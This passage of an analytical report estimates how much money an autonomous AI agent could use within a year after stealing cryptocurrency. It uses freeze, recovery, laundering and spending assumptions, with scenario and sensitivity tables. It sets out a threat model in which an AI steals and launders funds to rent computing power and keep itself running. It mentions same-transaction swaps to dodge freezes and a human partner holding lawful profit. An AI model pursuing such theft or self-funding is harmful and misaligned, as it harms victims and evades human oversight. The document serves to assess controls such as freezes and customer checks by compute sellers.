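All five inputs other than S are assumptions, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Stablecoins made up about 54% of the money in the Binance theft, close to the assumed f of 0.6. For a smart contract exploit, 0.6 may be too high, because an agent can swap the tokens for ether in the same transaction as the theft, making f effectively zero before anyone can react.

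The product of f and p, which is the share of stolen money that issuers freeze, is easier to check than p alone. The assumed values put it at 12%. Global Ledger's figure for 2025, excluding the money that the Nobitex attackers destroyed, is about 7.4%, and in the second half of the year it was under 1%. The assumed values therefore somewhat overstate how effective the controls are.

An r of 7% matches the share of thefts with any recovery in early 2026. It is also close to the 2025 figures by value, when returned money was 6.5% of everything stolen and about 7.2% of the stolen money that nobody had frozen. r would be lower for an agent that ignored bounties, and might be higher for one that kept its key on a rented server, if police found the server within the year.

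The Binance thieves lost 9% to 12% on their rushed swaps, and a broker would charge a fee on top. A 12% loss followed by a 10% fee comes to about 21%, so setting d at 0.15 means assuming the agent avoids one of these losses or gets better terms. The highest estimate is from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, which found that North Korea gets only a third of the coins' value in some transactions, according to Reuters' *Crypto crash threatens North Korea's stolen funds* (2022). That would make d about 0.67 for those transactions, but the figure is more than four years old.

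The evidence for m is the weakest. Global Ledger's count of the money stolen in 2025 is probably out of date. It lists 48.8% as unspent, which seems to support an m of about 0.5. That includes $1.61 billion from the first half of the year, more than all the thefts other than Bybit took in those six months. After allowing for what other victims had frozen or got back, at least about $500 million of it must have been Bybit money. According to Security Alliance's figures, a similar amount, about $460 million, had not yet been laundered in June. If the thieves sold that money by September, the unspent share for the year was nearer 37%.

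Even an accurate count would only show how much money human thieves had left untouched. An AI agent might want to spend faster than they do, because computing power is useful to it immediately, but it has fewer people to help it. An m of 0.5 is a guess that balances the two.

### Three other scenarios

| | One $10 million theft | One $1 billion theft | Twenty $500,000 thefts | $10 million of lawful profit, held by a human partner |
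|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| p | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0 |
| r | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |
| d | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| m | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Usable within a year | $3.5 million | $86 million | $5.6 million | $6.3 million |
| Share of the sum taken | 35% | 9% | 56% | 63% |

For the billion-dollar theft, f and p are close to the Binance figures. A d of 0.3 allows for rushed swaps and a broker's fee of about 20%. The value of m is low because an agent without a network of launderers would find it hard to spend hundreds of millions of dollars in a year, since suppliers of computing power want to know who is placing a large order.

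If the billion dollars were mostly in ether, as in the Bybit theft, issuers might freeze only 2% of it, and the usable amount would rise to $130 million. But if the agent had launderers as good as North Korea's and could spend everything within the year, the usable amount would rise to $432 million even with the Binance-style freezes. In a very large theft, the people who help an agent cash out could therefore matter more than the freezes. Even $86 million, less than 9% of the billion, would rent about 1,800 GPUs for a year.

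The scenario with small thefts uses $500,000 because Sypalo and Syrotin found an average loss of $520,000 on BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain with many minor exploits. The lower p and r are guesses, based on small thefts attracting fewer investigators. The higher m is also a guess, which assumes that small sums are easier to spend. It accounts for about two-thirds of the difference from the single $10 million theft.

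Twenty thefts would also be a lot for one agent. Sypalo and Syrotin counted only 50 on BNB Smart Chain in six months. Investigators might link the thefts to each other. Global Ledger connected the Bybit theft to two others partly because the thieves had reused self-custody wallets. An agent that pooled its takings could lose the proceeds of all twenty thefts after one successful trace.

If the money is lawful trading profit, no victim asks for a freeze, and the human partner can open accounts in their own name and say truthfully where the money came from. The assumed d of 0.3 covers tax and the partner's share. The main risk to the agent is that the partner keeps everything, since the agent can't sue. A one-in-five chance of that would reduce the average usable amount from $6.3 million to $5.0 million.

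The large share in this scenario depends on the agent first earning $10 million. On the same assumptions, the roughly $1 million in tokens that Terminal of Truths held on paper would give about $630,000. A human partner also restores the deterrent missing when an agent acts alone, because police could arrest the partner for knowingly helping if the agent used the money for a cyberattack.

### Which input changes the answer most

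The usable amount is proportional to S, so a tenfold error in the size of the theft produces a tenfold error in the result. Among the other inputs, m has the largest effect. The table shows how the result for the $10 million theft changes when one input is varied and the others keep their original values.

| Input | Original value | Range, from best to worst for the agent | Usable amount | Effect of a change of 0.1 against the agent |
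|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.5 | 1 to 0.1 | $7.0 million to $0.7 million | −$700,000 |
| d | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.67 | $3.9 million to $1.4 million | −$410,000 |
| p | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.8 | $3.8 million to $2.1 million | −$240,000 |
| r | 0.07 | 0 to 0.2 | $3.7 million to $3.0 million | −$370,000 |
| f | 0.6 | 0 to 1 | $4.0 million to $3.2 million | −$80,000 |

The ranges are judgements, and m has one of the widest because so little is known about it. The last column removes the effect of range width by changing every input by the same amount, and m still ranks first.

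Halving m, from 0.5 to 0.25, would halve the usable amount. To get the same result through freezes alone, issuers would have to freeze about 93% of the freezable tokens in time, up from the assumed 20%. If hosting companies and other sellers check who is paying them, they may therefore limit an agent more than faster freezes would.

The effect of f is small only because the assumed p is low. If issuers froze 80% of the tokens they could freeze, an agent that held only stablecoins would keep about $0.8 million, and one that held none would keep $4.0 million.

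The estimate of $3.5 million is very rough. The usable amount would be about $140,000 if every input except f took its worst value for the agent, and $9.2 million if those inputs all took their best values. Even with $140,000, an agent that only wanted to keep running could operate one copy of a large open model for more than four months.

### Mistakes to avoid

News reports often count frozen money as recovered. CBS News ran the headline *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance*, but the article's text mentions only authority to "seize or restrain" the money. Prosecutors began the forfeiture case 11 days later (Casiano, 2026, *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto*).

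Binance first got back about $27.8 million, according to Jeong in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*. BitGo returned it by moving frozen tokens out of the thieves' wallet. That is 0.4% of the stolen money and about 1% of what companies and authorities had frozen or seized. In the formula, money that issuers freeze and later return belongs in p. Counting it in r as well would make the controls look stronger than they are.

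Investigators may still be able to trace money they haven't frozen. TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* describes most of the Binance money as "unaccounted for", but Elliptic could see $2.35 billion of it in addresses linked to the theft, although nobody had been able to freeze it.

Stolen money can sit dormant even when the controls have not stopped the thief. According to 38 North, North Korea still had $170 million in unlaundered stolen cryptocurrency in 2022, some of it from 2017. That was about 6% of the roughly $3 billion it stole between 2017 and 2023, so it evidently laundered much of the rest. Coins may also sit still because a launderer has already bought them and is waiting to resell them. The thief could then have spent the proceeds, even though the ledger shows no movement.

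Finally, a single famous case doesn't establish a freeze rate. Issuers froze 77% of the stablecoins stolen from Binance, and using that figure as p would leave the agent in the $10 million theft with $2.1 million to spend. Circle froze nothing in the Drift theft, and a p of zero would leave the agent with $4.0 million. Both thefts happened in 2026, and investigators attributed both to North Korea.
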